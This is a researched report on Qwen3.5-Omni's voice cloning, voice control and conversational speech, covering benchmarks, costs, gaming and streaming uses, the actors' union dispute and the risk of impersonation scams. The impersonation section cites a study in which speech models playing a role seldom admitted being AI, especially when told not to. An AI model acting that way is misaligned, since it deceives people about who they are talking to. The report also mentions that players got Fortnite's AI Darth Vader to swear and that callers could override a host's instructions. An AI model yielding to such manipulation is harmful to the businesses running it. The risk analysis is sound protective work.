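Listeners answered "different" 41% of the time when one recording was real and the other was a clone of the same person, and 31% of the time when both recordings were real. The clones therefore did worse than real recordings by about 10 percentage points. Most listeners didn't recognise the speakers, and people are bad at matching unfamiliar voices. The receptionist's colleagues, who know her voice, might be harder to satisfy than the hotel's guests.

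Tang and Groh also computed similarity scores with 11 speech models. The best model agreed with the majority of listeners on 79% of pairs, more than most individual listeners did, so the scores are informative. However, all 11 models had the same bias. Among pairs with equally high scores, listeners answered "same" less often when a pair included synthetic speech than when both recordings were real. If this also applies to Qwen's clones, a SIM of 0.833 overstates how much they sound like the original speakers. The network that MiniMax's test uses to compute SIM wasn't among the 11, and the size of the bias may be specific to Cartesia's clones.

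Baroudi and colleagues found an even weaker connection, although they instead asked listeners which of two recordings was real. Among five cloning methods, two of them from Qwen3-TTS, those with higher speaker scores tended to be less convincing. F5-TTS had the best speaker score on recordings of meetings but convinced listeners in only 1% of trials. A clone can evidently match the sound of a voice and still be obviously artificial. The test had only three listeners and five methods, so it is a reason to be cautious about similarity scores but not a precise measurement.

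Neither study can substitute for a test of Qwen3.5-Omni, but such a test would be cheap to run. Tang and Groh made a small extra set using ten new speakers and clones from CosyVoice 2, an older Alibaba model, and had 152 people judge 60 pairs. They consider the set too small to settle whether the bias applies to other systems, but a test of that size would be a reasonable first look at a model that nobody has tested this way. At Alibaba's prices, cloning ten voices would cost ten cents, plus the fee for generating the speech.

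## Voice control: changing volume, speed and emotion by asking

Users can change the volume, speed and emotion of Qwen3.5-Omni's voice by asking. Alibaba Cloud calls this voice control and gives "speak faster", "speak louder" and "speak cheerfully" as examples. A hotel guest can tell the model to speak louder on a noisy street or ask it to slow down while they write down directions.

The Qwen team published no test of how well the model follows such requests. Other researchers at Alibaba published one in September 2026, and Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus scored well below several other voice systems.

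### What voice control is and isn't

The phrase "voice control" more often means operating a device by speaking to it. If a guest asks a kiosk to dim the lights, the model has to call a tool, but its own speech doesn't need to change.

Voice control changes how the selected voice speaks. The developer picks the voice itself separately, in the settings, from 55 ready-made options (47 multilingual and eight for particular dialects).

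Many speech synthesisers accept markup tags in the text, which can, for example, set the speed of a phrase to 80% of normal. Tags are precise, but a developer or a program has to write them before the synthesiser speaks. With voice control, the user asks in ordinary words during the call, and the model has to decide how much to slow down when asked to speak "slower".

### How a request changes the speech

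Suppose the guest says, "Slower, please. When does the pool close?" The Thinker receives the encoded sound and writes a reply that doesn't specify a speed, perhaps "Of course. The pool closes at nine."

The Talker has to get the speed from context. The *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* says the Talker uses what it receives from the Thinker to adjust prosody, loudness and emotion as the conversation develops. Since the model doesn't transcribe the guest's speech, the request probably reaches the Talker through the Thinker's internal representations, though the words "Of course" may be a further clue.

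The Talker has no separate speed setting, so to speak more slowly it has to generate more speech tokens for the same words. At 80 ms per token, a sentence that normally takes 24 tokens lasts 1.92 seconds. At three-quarters of the speed, it would take 32 tokens and last 2.56 seconds, with longer vowels and pauses. To make a reply louder or more cheerful, the Talker has to choose different tokens.

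The server could also add "speaks slowly" to the Talker's system prompt after a request, but the Qwen team don't mention any such step.

When the model relies on context, the Thinker can write "Of course, I'll slow down" while the Talker carries on at the same speed, and a transcript of the call would not show the failure. *Interactive TTS* (Tian, Xia and colleagues, 2026) argues that developers find a model's decisions about style hard to supervise or interpret when it goes straight from context to sound. The paper's system first writes an instruction, such as "Speak slightly faster, at a moderately lower volume, with a reassuring tone", and passes it to a separate speech generator. A developer can read the instruction and see whether the system misunderstood the request or failed to carry it out.

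### Training

The Qwen team mention two kinds of training that probably matter for voice control. In the first stage of the Talker's training, they included tasks in which the model generated speech according to an instruction. They say this made the Talker do more than convert text to sound, but they don't specify how many of the examples concerned volume, speed or emotion.

Later they used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of outputs that people have ranked. For a preferred recording *w* and a rejected one *l*, the training minimises

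−log σ(*h*(*w*) − *h*(*l*)), where *h*(*y*) = β log(*p*(*y*) ÷ *p*₀(*y*)).

Here *p*(*y*) is the probability that the model being trained gives to recording *y*, *p*₀(*y*) is the probability before this training, β sets the strength of the preference, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. At the start, *p* and *p*₀ are equal, so σ gives 0.5. If β is 0.1 and training doubles the probability of the preferred recording and halves that of the other, σ gives about 0.53.

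The Qwen team don't say what the annotators judged when they compared recordings for DPO. DPO could teach the Talker to slow down on request if the annotators compared a recording that obeyed such a request with one that ignored it, but it would teach much less about this if they mainly chose the more natural recording. The team say that the final fine-tuning on particular speakers made the speech more controllable, but give no figures.

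### A score of 99.8 that doesn't measure the voice

The *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report*'s tests of generated speech cover only word errors and speaker similarity. Its most promising result for voice control is in another table, where Plus scores 99.8 for oral conversation on the harder track of URO-Bench. Two of the three test sets behind that score, the English and Chinese versions of GenStyle, concern speaking style.

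*URO-Bench* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2025) aims to test spoken dialogue, including the information a voice carries beyond its words. But the usual procedure grades the words and the sound separately. According to *CoSTA* (2026), a paper on making speech models more efficient, a speech recogniser transcribes the model's answer and GPT-4o mini grades the transcript. Other software estimates how clear and natural the audio is, but this doesn't show whether the voice became faster or happier.

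*CoSTA* used 12 other URO-Bench test sets, so GenStyle could have its own procedure. However, the Qwen team list the 99.8 among their tests of written responses, so it almost certainly reflects only the text. A reply such as "Hooray, the pool is open until nine!" could then earn full marks for cheerfulness even if the Talker would read it in a flat voice. The test also barely separates the models, since Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 99.2 and Flash 98.7.

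This gap is common in speech benchmarks. *ParaS2S* (2025), which introduces its own benchmark, compares ten earlier ones and lists only StyleTalk as grading the style of the output.

### VStyle

*VStyle* (Zhan, Han and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test that grades how a model's spoken replies sound. It has 1,523 spoken prompts in English and Chinese. Some ask for a particular speed, volume, pitch, emotion, age or gender, while others describe a style more freely or set up a role to play. In the "empathy" prompts, an upset or excited user talks to the model as they would to a friend, and the model has to choose a suitable tone by itself.

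Gemini 2.5 Pro, which can process audio, listens to each answer and gives it a score:

- 1 if the words are wrong
- 2 if the words are right but the style is wrong
- 3 if the style is partly right
- 4 if the style is right but the speech sounds unnatural
- 5 if the style is right and the speech sounds natural

Zhan and colleagues had five experts rate about half the prompts. The rank correlation between Gemini's scores and the experts' average was 0.77 in English and 0.73 in Chinese, similar to the correlation between individual experts (0.79 and 0.71). Gemini is therefore a reasonable substitute for a human judge here, though it can be wrong about any single answer.

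Tian and colleagues ran the test on Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus and other systems. These are some of the results:

| System | Speed | Volume | Emotion | Empathy | Overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Interactive TTS | 4.30 | 4.33 | 4.62 | 3.55 | 3.82 |
| Qwen-Audio-3.0-Realtime | 4.08 | 3.92 | 3.85 | 3.11 | 3.64 |
| GPT-4o Audio | 3.45 | 4.05 | 3.62 | 3.68 | 3.53 |
| Doubao-S2S | 3.75 | 3.95 | 3.87 | 3.47 | 3.46 |
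| Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus | 2.88 | 2.95 | 3.48 | 3.36 | 2.85 |
| Kimi-Audio | 2.75 | 3.23 | 3.46 | 2.86 | 2.57 |
| Qwen3-Omni | 2.31 | 2.02 | 2.92 | 3.00 | 2.42 |

Plus is clearly better than its predecessor, especially on volume, so the new feature seems real. But its average on speed and volume is just below 3, the score for a style that is only partly right. It scores higher on emotion when the prompt names one from a fixed list (3.48) than when the prompt describes the feeling freely (2.94).

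Plus also scored higher on empathy than Qwen-Audio-3.0-Realtime, although that model did much better on direct requests. This may be because the Talker takes so much of its style from context. The Thinker is also good at kind wording, which might influence the judge.

Zhan and colleagues' speed and volume scores are all multiples of 0.05, which suggests only 20 prompts per language, or 40 in total. If scores for single prompts vary by about one point, the standard error of an average is 1 ÷ √40 ≈ 0.16. The difference between Plus and Kimi-Audio on speed could therefore easily be chance, but the 1.2-point gap between Plus and Qwen-Audio-3.0-Realtime is unlikely to be.

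The top row deserves some scepticism. Interactive TTS is Tian and colleagues' own system, and they used Gemini 2.5 Pro both to select its training examples and to grade it. It also only voices replies, and Qwen-Audio-3.0-Realtime generated the ones in this test. There is less reason to doubt the low score for Plus, since the researchers work for the company that makes Plus.

It is less clear which part of the model is at fault. Tian and colleagues also tested Qwen3-Omni's Talker with text from Qwen-Audio-3.0-Realtime instead of from its own Thinker. Its overall score rose from 2.42 to 3.22, and its speed score from 2.31 to 3.23. An answer with the wrong words gets a 1 however it sounds, so many of Qwen3-Omni's failures were probably caused by the text. Some of the low scores for Plus may have the same cause, but nobody appears to have tried this experiment with Qwen3.5-Omni's Talker.

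Plus did worse on a second benchmark, *SpeechParaling-Bench* (Liu, Yin and colleagues, 2026), in which an audio model compares each answer with one from a strong reference system, Doubao in Chinese and Gemini in English. When Tian and colleagues ran it, Plus won 13.3% of these comparisons overall, while Qwen-Audio-3.0-Realtime won 37.9%. On the part where the model has to read a sentence in a specified way, Plus won only 7.2%.

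Win rates can exaggerate a difference, because a system that is always slightly worse than the reference has a win rate of zero. The benchmark also covers over 100 features, many of which Alibaba never advertised for Qwen3.5-Omni. VStyle's separate scores for speed, volume and emotion are better evidence about voice control.

For now, a developer who needs reliably slow or loud speech would do better to change the playback speed or volume on the device, though this doesn't work for emotion.

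### Hard cases

Suppose the guest asks the model to speak cheerfully, then asks about a booking that the hotel has cancelled. The model could deliver the news cheerfully, as instructed, or drop the tone because it no longer fits. Most people would probably prefer the second, but the model may have dropped the tone simply because it failed to retain the instruction. The Thinker might also make the wording more cheerful, which would be worse if it made the cancellation sound less serious.

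No published test establishes how Qwen3.5-Omni responds when asked to change its volume, speed or emotion. Tian and colleagues come closest with a set of 6,300 samples for testing speech generators. Half of the samples have neutral text, so the instruction has to determine the style. They didn't test Qwen3.5-Omni on it, and neutral text is easier than text that conflicts with the instruction. *StyleBench* (2026) is also useful because it keeps the words of the answer the same while a model is told to strengthen or weaken a style over several turns, so only the voice can account for a difference.

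Some requests should apply only temporarily. If the guest says "Read me the address slowly", the model should return to its normal speed afterwards, but "I'm hard of hearing, please speak up" should last for the whole call. Both requests remain in the conversation's history, so the Talker has to infer how long each applies.

The evidence on this is partial. Plus does badly at changing style within a reply. It scored 2.60 on the VStyle prompts that test this and had a 6.7% win rate on those in SpeechParaling-Bench, so it would probably have trouble slowing down for the address alone. *Style Amnesia* (2025) found the opposite problem in earlier voice models, which could speak fast when told to at the start of a conversation but didn't keep it up in later turns. The Qwen team trained the Thinker to follow instructions better over long conversations, but they don't describe similar training for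 the Talker.

Emotion can also conflict with a cloned voice. A reply may keep the manner of the sample, or a strong emotion may make the receptionist sound like somebody else. Tian and colleagues describe this drift away from the cloned voice as a common problem in systems that change style often.

Tian and colleagues reduced it in their own system, partly by keeping the speaker's sample in the system prompt at every turn, much as Qwen3.5-Omni's Talker appears to do. But the prompt may not be enough. Seventeen listeners rated how well the voice stayed the same across 21 styles. Before its main rounds of training, the system scored 4.15, barely above the 4.12 of the model it started from. The researchers then repeatedly generated several versions of each sentence, selected the one that best combined the requested style with the right voice, and trained the model on it, which raised the score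 to 4.48. A final stage of DPO, which favoured speech that suited the conversation, raised it slightly to 4.51.

The Qwen team don't report doing this for Qwen3.5-Omni, and they published no similarity scores for clones speaking with a requested emotion. Speaker similarity software alone might not show whether a clone still sounds like the speaker, because a large change of style can lower the score even when listeners recognise the voice.

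## Uses in live streaming and games

Alibaba does not mention hosting shopping streams or playing game characters in its descriptions of Qwen3.5-Omni, and no shop or game studio appears to have announced that it uses the model for either. The model seems well suited to both, since it can talk in a chosen voice and ignore background noise.

### What Alibaba offers the model for

The sample programs in Alibaba Cloud's launch-week guide set the model up as a hotel's customer service agent or a witty personal assistant. Qwen's product page for Flash lists text creation, voice assistants and multimedia analysis.

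The Decoder describes two launch demos involving games. In one, the model found violent scenes in video games and listed them with timestamps and risk levels. In the other, it programmed a working snake game from a spoken description and a video clip. Neither task requires semantic interruption, voice cloning or voice control.

Alibaba Cloud's *Omni-modal overview* lists "live-stream analysis" among the uses of real-time conversation. This presumably means watching a stream and answering questions about it. Alibaba now recommends Qwen3.5-Omni's successor, Qwen3.8-Omni-Flash-Realtime, for this, but still recommends Qwen3.5-Omni for spoken answers to uploaded recordings and for voice cloning.

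Alibaba owns Taobao, one of China's largest shopping platforms, which would be an obvious place to try an AI host. Any claim that Alibaba has done so with this model would be a guess.

### An AI host for a shopping stream

For a shop that sells kettles in an evening stream, voice cloning is the most suitable feature, because a clone of the owner's voice lets the host sound like the same person every night.

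Semantic interruption is less useful in a shopping stream than it seems, because most viewers type their comments. Typed chatter can't interrupt the host because it isn't part of the audio. Typed questions can't reach the model either through the input method described in the launch guide, which takes sound (required) and images (optional). The shop would need extra software to choose the comments worth answering and pass them to the model, for example by reading them aloud.

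That software can also wait until the host has finished a sentence. In the manual mode of Alibaba Cloud's API, the developer's program decides when a question is complete and when to request a reply. This suits a host better than automatic detection, in which the model normally speaks only after somebody else has. A host has to keep selling when nobody asks anything, so the program would have to prompt it for each new pitch. However, manual mode turns off semantic interruption.

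Semantic interruption matters more if the shop lets viewers call in or if a human co-host joins the AI host. The AI host should then keep talking when someone says "uh-huh" but stop when someone asks, "Wait, is that the small one?"

Voice control could make the host sound excited about a discount and calm about a complaint. In the VStyle test, Plus only partly followed requests about speed and volume, so the shop shouldn't rely on it. The model also takes orders from anyone speaking to it, so a caller could make the host whisper for the rest of the pitch. The shop would have to forbid this in the model's written instructions, which the model might not obey.

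A host also needs correct prices and stock levels. The model can fetch these by calling the shop's own software, but Alibaba doesn't allow tool calls and web search in the same session. The shop should probably choose tool calls. Both versions did poorly on the arena tasks that required an action, so ordinary software should take the orders.

### A game character with several players

Suppose four players explore a castle with an AI guide. They talk to the guide and to each other, often at once. As with the child in the hotel, semantic interruption isn't designed to ignore a remark meant for somebody else, such as "Look out, behind you!"

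The game can handle this in three ways:

- It can mix the four microphones into one signal. The guide then hears everybody, but overlapping speech is harder to understand, and the model has only the sound of each voice to work out who said what.
- It can open a connection for each player. Each player's speech stays separate, but the game now has four guides with separate memories, and they may talk over each other.
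- It can make players hold down a key to address the guide, and send only that player's speech.

The third is the most practical, and many players already use such a key for voice chat. It needs manual mode, so the developer again gives up semantic interruption for a simpler method that works. Manual mode isn't available over WebRTC, so the game would probably need its own echo cancellation for players without headphones.

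Alibaba Cloud's API does accept sound with two or four channels, which might help to separate people in a room, but only with Qwen3.8.

Cloning would give the guide a distinctive voice, and voice control could let it whisper near a sleeping dragon. But Flash needs about a quarter of a second, plus network delay, to start speaking after a player releases the key, which is fine for a riddle but slow for a warning in a fight. Alibaba recommends sending one image per second, so if the guide also watches the screen, a fast attack could be over before the model receives a picture of it.

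### Sessions, memory and traffic

A connection lasts at most 120 minutes, so a six-hour stream needs at least three connections. The voice carries over to each new session, but the earlier conversation doesn't unless the developer supplies a summary.

This loss matters less because the model keeps only a short history anyway. Flash keeps at most 80 turns or 480 seconds of audio, and Plus keeps at most 100 turns or 600 seconds. The ten hours of audio in Alibaba's launch claims apply to recordings. If a host running on Flash promises a viewer free delivery, it may have no record of the promise after eight more minutes of talk, and a game character may lose the player's name. Information that has to last longer needs to be in the instructions or a database.

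Qwen's product page also lists limits for Flash of 60 requests and 100,000 tokens a minute. The request limit is mild because Alibaba Cloud counts only new connections as requests, not replies within a connection, and sets no separate limit on simultaneous connections.

The token limit is much tighter, because the model processes the remembered conversation again for every reply. At 7 tokens per second, eight minutes of audio is 3,360 tokens. A character that replies every 30 seconds would use at least 6,720 tokens a minute once its memory was full. If Alibaba counts tokens for this limit as it does for billing, the standard allowance would cover about 14 such characters at once, far too few for a popular game. A large studio would have to negotiate a higher limit.

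Pictures make it worse. Alibaba charges one token per 32 × 32 pixels, or 880 tokens for an image of 1,280 × 720. Its sample calculator bills one image for every two seconds of video, and Flash remembers up to 120 seconds, so each reply could involve

880 × 60 = 52,800 tokens.

Two replies a minute would then exceed the allowance. The game already has the dragon's position in its data, so it makes far more sense to send the character a text description of what is happening.

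### What an hour costs

In July 2026, Qwen listed Flash at 27 yuan per million tokens of audio input and 107 yuan per million tokens of audio output, with no charge for the accompanying text. The model's speech counts as 12.5 tokens per second.

Here is an upper-end estimate for one hour with a reply every 30 seconds, if sound flows in both directions the whole time:

| Item | Tokens | Cost in yuan |
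| --- | --- | --- |
| The model's speech | 45,000 | 4.82 |
| New sound sent to the model | 25,200 | 0.68 |
| Earlier audio, processed again for 120 replies | 403,200 | 10.89 |
| Total | 473,400 | 16.38 |

Multiplying the listed prices by an hour of audio gives 5.50 yuan, a third of the total. The last item in the table is the least certain. It is a little too high because it treats the memory as full from the start. It also counts all remembered audio as 7 tokens per second, and could reach 19.44 yuan if Alibaba counts the model's own past speech at 12.5 tokens per second. Written instructions, images and the surcharge for a cloned voice would cost extra.

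Each of these costs is small for a shop, but they add up for a game. Suppose a player and a character each talk for ten minutes in every hour, again with a reply every 30 seconds. The new speech costs less than 1 yuan, but the remembered audio brings the total to about 10 yuan. A player who spent 30 hours with the character would cost the studio about 300 yuan, and may have paid for the game only once. The studio could save money by starting new sessions often, but the character's memory would then be even shorter.

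Newer prices are lower, though perhaps not for this purpose. 凤凰网科技 reports that Qwen3.8-Omni-Flash cut the price of an hour of audio input by more than 98%, but that model produces only text. The realtime version can speak, but Alibaba charges for both the text and the audio of its replies, and the report doesn't mention output prices. Even with free input, an hour of continuous speech would cost 4.82 yuan at Flash's old rate.

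### AI voices that are already in use

One of the best-known AI-hosted sales took place on the platform of a competitor, the Chinese technology company Baidu. On 15 June 2025, digital copies of Luo Yonghao, an entrepreneur turned livestream seller, and his co-host hosted a stream that lasted more than six hours. Baidu reported over 13 million views and sales of 55 million yuan.

Baidu also said that the copies took more orders for some kinds of product than Luo had in person the month before. That isn't a fair test of AI against a human, because the earlier stream was about two hours shorter and the copies had novelty on their side. Viewers also came for Luo, who was already famous. An unknown shop with an equally good AI host couldn't expect anything similar. What the event does establish is that a synthetic host can hold a large sale together for an evening, with the host's consent and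 a big company's engineers behind it. (Streams that copy celebrities without consent are another matter.)

In games, the closest match to what Qwen3.5-Omni offers is the Darth Vader that Epic Games added to *Fortnite* in May 2025. Players could talk to him, and he answered in the voice of James Earl Jones, the original actor, who had died the year before and whose family had agreed to its use. Epic used separate programs, with Google's Gemini generating the replies and ElevenLabs' software converting them to speech. Players soon got Vader to swear, and Epic rushed out a fix. Semantic interruption and better prosody would not have prevented this, since the problem was the wording of the replies.

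*Arc Raiders*, a shooter from the Swedish company Embark Studios, uses AI voices more cautiously. Embark hires actors and, with permission in their contracts, generates some of the lines from their recordings. The game's publisher, Nexon, reported selling more than 4 million copies within two weeks of its October 2025 release. The AI voices evidently didn't stop the game from becoming a hit, but sales figures don't measure whether players liked them. Because the lines are fixed in advance, the game also isn't evidence that players want to converse with characters.

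### The actors' objections and the 2025 agreement

SAG-AFTRA, the American union that represents many video game performers, filed a labour complaint against an Epic subsidiary over Vader. The union accepted that an actor's family could license his voice, but objected that the company had replaced work its members could have done without giving notice or bargaining over the terms.

The union's video game performers had been on strike since July 2024, mainly over AI. They feared that a studio could record an actor once and generate new performances without asking or paying. They also argued that the studios' proposals left some movement performers unprotected, because a studio could treat their work as mere data.

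The studios replied that the two sides had already agreed on 24 of 25 proposals, and that their offer on AI required consent and fair pay for every performer the contract covered. Studios also have practical reasons to use synthetic voices. Embark can add a line for a new item without calling an actor back, and a character like Vader can't work from recorded lines because nobody knows what players will ask.

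The union suspended the strike in June 2025, and about 95% of the members who voted approved the new agreement in July. It requires studios to get consent for a digital replica (a synthetic version of a performer's voice or likeness) and disclose how they intend to use it. Performers can suspend their consent to the generation of new material during a strike. Pay rose 15.17% immediately, with further increases of 3% in November 2025, 2026 and 2027.

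Disclosure rules are hard to apply to conversational characters. A studio can show an actor a script, but it can't list everything a clone will say over thousands of hours of conversation. It can only describe the role and the limits it has set, and Darth Vader's swearing in *Fortnite* suggests that those limits may not hold. A studio could avoid this problem by using one of Alibaba's ready-made voices, which copies nobody in its cast. But that wouldn't address the union's complaint about Vader, where the family had consented and the concern was lost work.

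## Impersonation: what a cloned voice that can converse adds

The actors' dispute is over voices that studios copy openly, but someone could also copy a voice in secret. For instance, a scammer could call the hotel receptionist's father in her voice, tell him she has had an accident and ask for money. A model like Qwen3.5-Omni could also answer his questions in her voice.

The worry that the model makes impersonation worse combines five claims:

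1. A short public recording is enough to copy a voice.
2. Listeners take the copy for the real person.
3. The copy can hold a live conversation, where older fakes only played a message.
4. Many people can get it cheaply.
5. It therefore adds harm beyond what existing tools cause.

Cloning a voice is cheap and needs little recorded speech. It is much less clear how convincing a clone would be in a conversation, or how much harm Qwen3.5-Omni would add.

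### How much speech a clone needs

Alibaba recommends 10 to 20 seconds of speech for a clone, and many people have an interview, a talk or a video online that contains that much.

In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) made convincing clones from short samples. They used ElevenLabs' software to clone the voices of 220 Americans from two recordings each, probably single sentences read aloud, and most listeners accepted the clones as the voices of the same people. Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025), in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, used about four minutes of speech per person, so their study is weaker evidence that short samples are enough.

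A longer sample may not make the clone more faithful. In *Voice "Cloning" is Style Transfer*, Zhou, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) cloned the voices of 86 non-native English speakers with ElevenLabs and two open-source systems, using one-sentence samples that averaged about five seconds. Listeners found the clones warmer, more authoritative, closer to native English and more like customer service agents than the real speakers. The style changes also appeared with samples averaging 37 seconds. If Qwen3.5-Omni behaves similarly, a receptionist with a strong accent might be hard to copy well, however much of her speech is online.

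### Whether listeners believe the clone

Barrington and colleagues asked 304 listeners whether two recordings came from the same person, without mentioning AI. The median listener answered "same" for 83% of the pairs that combined a real recording with a clone of the speaker. The figure was 100% for two real recordings of the same person and 11% for two different people with similar voices.

Tang and Groh's listeners were harder to convince, but they doubted real recordings almost as often as clones. In both studies, clones were somewhat less convincing than real recordings but still convinced listeners most of the time.

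In other experiments, listeners judged whether a voice sounded human at all. Barrington and colleagues tested this with 300 more listeners. Lavan and colleagues compared 40 real speakers with their clones in two experiments with 50 listeners each. The second experiment also included generic AI voices that didn't copy anyone. For *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general*, Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues (2026) played the same real and cloned recordings to 172 people aged 18 to 30.

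| Study | Clones judged human | Real voices judged human |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Barrington and colleagues | 39% | 67% |
| Lavan and colleagues, clones and real voices | 58% | 62% |
| Lavan and colleagues, with generic AI voices added | 70% | 72% |
| Ivory and colleagues | 49% | 56% |

In the last three rows, listeners could barely tell cloned voices from human ones. Ivory and colleagues' participants were right 54% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

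Barrington and colleagues' listeners did better, perhaps because their recordings contained more clues. Every listener correctly identified six of the recordings, all of them real voices with background noise, mouth clicks and plenty of "um"s. Lavan and colleagues had removed breaths, clicks and hesitations from both the real voices and the clones, so that obvious flaws wouldn't give either away. A telephone call from a real daughter would contain such sounds, so their study may make detection look harder than it is.

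On the other hand, all the listeners in the table knew that some of the voices were artificial, which made them suspicious even of real people. Lavan and colleagues' listeners judged the same human recordings to be human 81% of the time when the AI voices in the test were generic, but only 62% of the time when the AI voices were clones. The receptionist's father would have no such warning. Ivory and colleagues expect detection to be worse in real life for this reason, and I see no good argument against that.

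Listeners in Ivory and colleagues' study were also almost as confident in their incorrect answers about voices as in their correct ones, averaging 3.74 and 3.83 on a five-point scale. Training may not help much. In *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech* (2026), brief training changed how listeners' brains responded to AI voices but didn't make the listeners better at identifying them.

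In *Can You Tell It's AI?*, Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues (2026) played 22 people the first 10 to 15 seconds of simulated scam calls about bank fraud, unpaid tax, a lottery and a prize. Half of the 16 clips used AI voices and half used human readers. Participants classified 37.5% correctly, worse than guessing. Most participants took six of the eight AI clips for human and five of the eight human clips for AI.

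This striking result is fragile because the study used only two AI voices and two human readers. The readers also had to say scripted "uh"s and "um"s, which may have made them sound unnatural. The AI voices were stock voices, so the experiment doesn't test whether anyone would mistake a clone for a particular person.

### Relatives and strangers

Most of these experiments used listeners who had never met the speakers. Knowing the voice, as a father knows his daughter's, seems to help. In *Perception and Social Evaluation of Cloned and Recorded Voices*, 47 people rated clones and recordings of themselves and a friend, and 47 strangers rated the same voices. People who knew the speaker found the clone less trustworthy than the recording or about as trustworthy, while strangers tended to find it more trustworthy.

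The 177 listeners in Zhou and colleagues' study also didn't know the speakers, and they too trusted the cloned voices more than the real ones. A clone may therefore be better suited to impersonating an official the victim has never spoken to than to impersonating a relative.

However, ratings from a quiet experiment don't reliably predict how people will respond to a frightening phone call. *You Creep! It Really Worked!* (2025) describes simulated scam calls with seven pairs of relatives or friends. One member of each pair received a call in the other's cloned voice that appeared to come from the other's number. The researchers found that this combination was highly persuasive. Because the study had only 14 participants and the calls showed a trusted number, it can't establish how much of the effect came from the voice. Still, the result makes it hard to argue that families are safe because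 they know each other well.

None of these studies tested voices from Qwen3.5-Omni. The model's similarity scores suggest that its clones would also convince many listeners, but such scores overstated how closely other synthetic voices resembled the speakers they copied.

### What live conversation changes

If the father asks which hospital his daughter is in, a recorded message carries on regardless. Qwen3.5-Omni would answer.

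A cloned voice that can converse weakens Barrington and colleagues' advice to keep a suspicious caller talking, for example with open-ended questions. They based it on their finding that listeners judged longer and unscripted clips more accurately. In a follow-up with 30 new listeners, median accuracy was 77% for unscripted speech and 57% for scripted speech, although the researchers couldn't separate the effect of scripting from that of length. An open-ended question exposes a recording at once, but a model that can reply will answer it, so the listener only gets more speech to judge.

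Delays before replies may also give away an impersonation. People often leave gaps of only a couple of hundred milliseconds between turns, according to *Perfecting Human-AI Interaction at Clinical Scale* (2026), a paper on voice agents in healthcare. *Mitigating Response Delays in Free-Form Conversations with LLM-powered Intelligent Virtual Agents* (2025) cites research in which replies began to feel unnatural after two seconds, and silences of more than four seconds disrupted the conversation.

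With the default 800 ms of silence added to the times that Artificial Analysis measured, the father would probably wait about 1.6 seconds for Qwen3.5-Omni Flash, which is under the two-second threshold, and about 3.4 seconds for Plus, which is over it. The telephone network would add a little more. Flash might pass for someone who is upset or thinking, but Plus would regularly be slow enough to seem odd.

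Turn-taking could matter as much as speed. A caller impersonating a man's daughter is less convincing if it falls silent at every "uh-huh" or keeps talking when he says "wait". Semantic interruption is meant to prevent both faults, but the Qwen team published no score for it.

Quick replies and smooth turn-taking probably make a cloned caller harder to detect. No study appears to have measured this, for example by varying the same clone's reply delay and asking listeners whether they believed the caller was real.

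The closest evidence suggests that timing isn't the main problem. In *Human or Machine?* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026), 28 people recorded short conversations with nine voice systems from 2024 and 2025. The researchers evened out the pauses, so that slow replies wouldn't give the machines away. Then 397 people listened to recordings and judged whether the second speaker was human:

| Second speaker | Judged human, English | Judged human, Chinese |
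| --- | --- | --- |
| Real person | 87% | 70% |
| Best voice system in each language | 31% | 23% |
| Qwen3 | 7% | 16% |
| Scripted dialogue in cloned voices (Spark-TTS) | 26% | 37% |
| Scripted dialogue in cloned voices (Nari) | 38% | None |

Even with normal pauses, listeners identified the voice systems as machines most of the time. The systems kept track of the conversation almost as well as people do, but their regular rhythm, misplaced stress, lack of "um"s and generally mechanical manner revealed that they were machines.

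The scripted dialogues, which used cloned voices and words written to resemble ordinary talk, beat most of the systems that actually conversed. This suggests that those systems' weakness was their conversation more than their voices.

I would not rely heavily on this for Qwen3.5-Omni, which is newer than all nine systems and whose Talker receives context that should improve its rhythm and emotion. The participants were also playing a game in which they earned points for spotting machines, while a worried parent would be thinking about other things. However, Plus only partly followed requests about speaking style in VStyle, which could limit its use for impersonating someone who is hurt.

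Asking callers outright whether they are AI is not a dependable test. It can expose an AI that discloses what it is, but a denial doesn't show that the caller is human. *RealityTest* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, collected 3,152 responses from people asked to imagine being unsure whether they were talking to an AI. Only 31% of the responses included a direct question about this, and the share was lowest in scenarios involving deception. When the researchers directly asked six speech models that were playing a role, the models disclosed being AI between 10% and 57% of the time, depending on the model. The best models did so in at most 27% of cases when instructed not to.

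### Who can get it, and at what price

Price is unlikely to deter impersonators. Creating a voice costs almost nothing, and at Flash's July 2026 prices, a ten-minute conversation with a reply every 30 seconds would cost about 2 yuan (well under half a US dollar), before the surcharge for a cloned voice.

Cloning was already cheap, though. ElevenLabs offered it for as little as $5 a month in 2024, according to Barrington and colleagues. The labor of a person who could do the talking used to cost more. A model that can converse removes most of that cost, and it can take part in many calls at once.

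Using the service still requires an Alibaba Cloud account and some programming. The programming is fairly light, because Alibaba Cloud's instructions include a sample program that creates a voice and starts a conversation in it. A very large number of developers, though not everyone, could therefore use the feature.

### Documented cases and losses

The best-known political case used a recorded message, with no conversation. In January 2024, before the New Hampshire primary, tens of thousands of Democratic voters received a call in which a clone of President Biden's voice told them not to vote. A magician had made the audio with ElevenLabs' software for $150. Barrington and colleagues recount that the political consultant behind the call was fined $6 million and the company that transmitted it was fined $1 million.

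In February 2025, callers using what seemed to be a clone of Italian defence minister Guido Crosetto's voice persuaded Massimo Moratti, the former owner of the football club Inter Milan, to transfer nearly €1 million, which police later froze. In May, the FBI warned that people posing as senior US officials had been sending text messages and AI-generated voice messages. In June, someone imitating Secretary of State Marco Rubio contacted three foreign ministers, a governor and a member of Congress, and left voice messages for at least two of them.

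Celebrities have also been impersonated on shopping streams. In November 2025 the Chinese actress Wen Zhengrong found streams selling products with AI copies of her. When she commented on one to ask who she was if the host was Wen Zhengrong, she was blocked.

All of these cases predate Qwen3.5-Omni, so they don't show whether anyone has misused it since its release. They suggest that impostors often manage without a model that can converse. The Biden call and the Rubio voice messages were recordings, and it isn't clear that software did the talking in the Italian calls.

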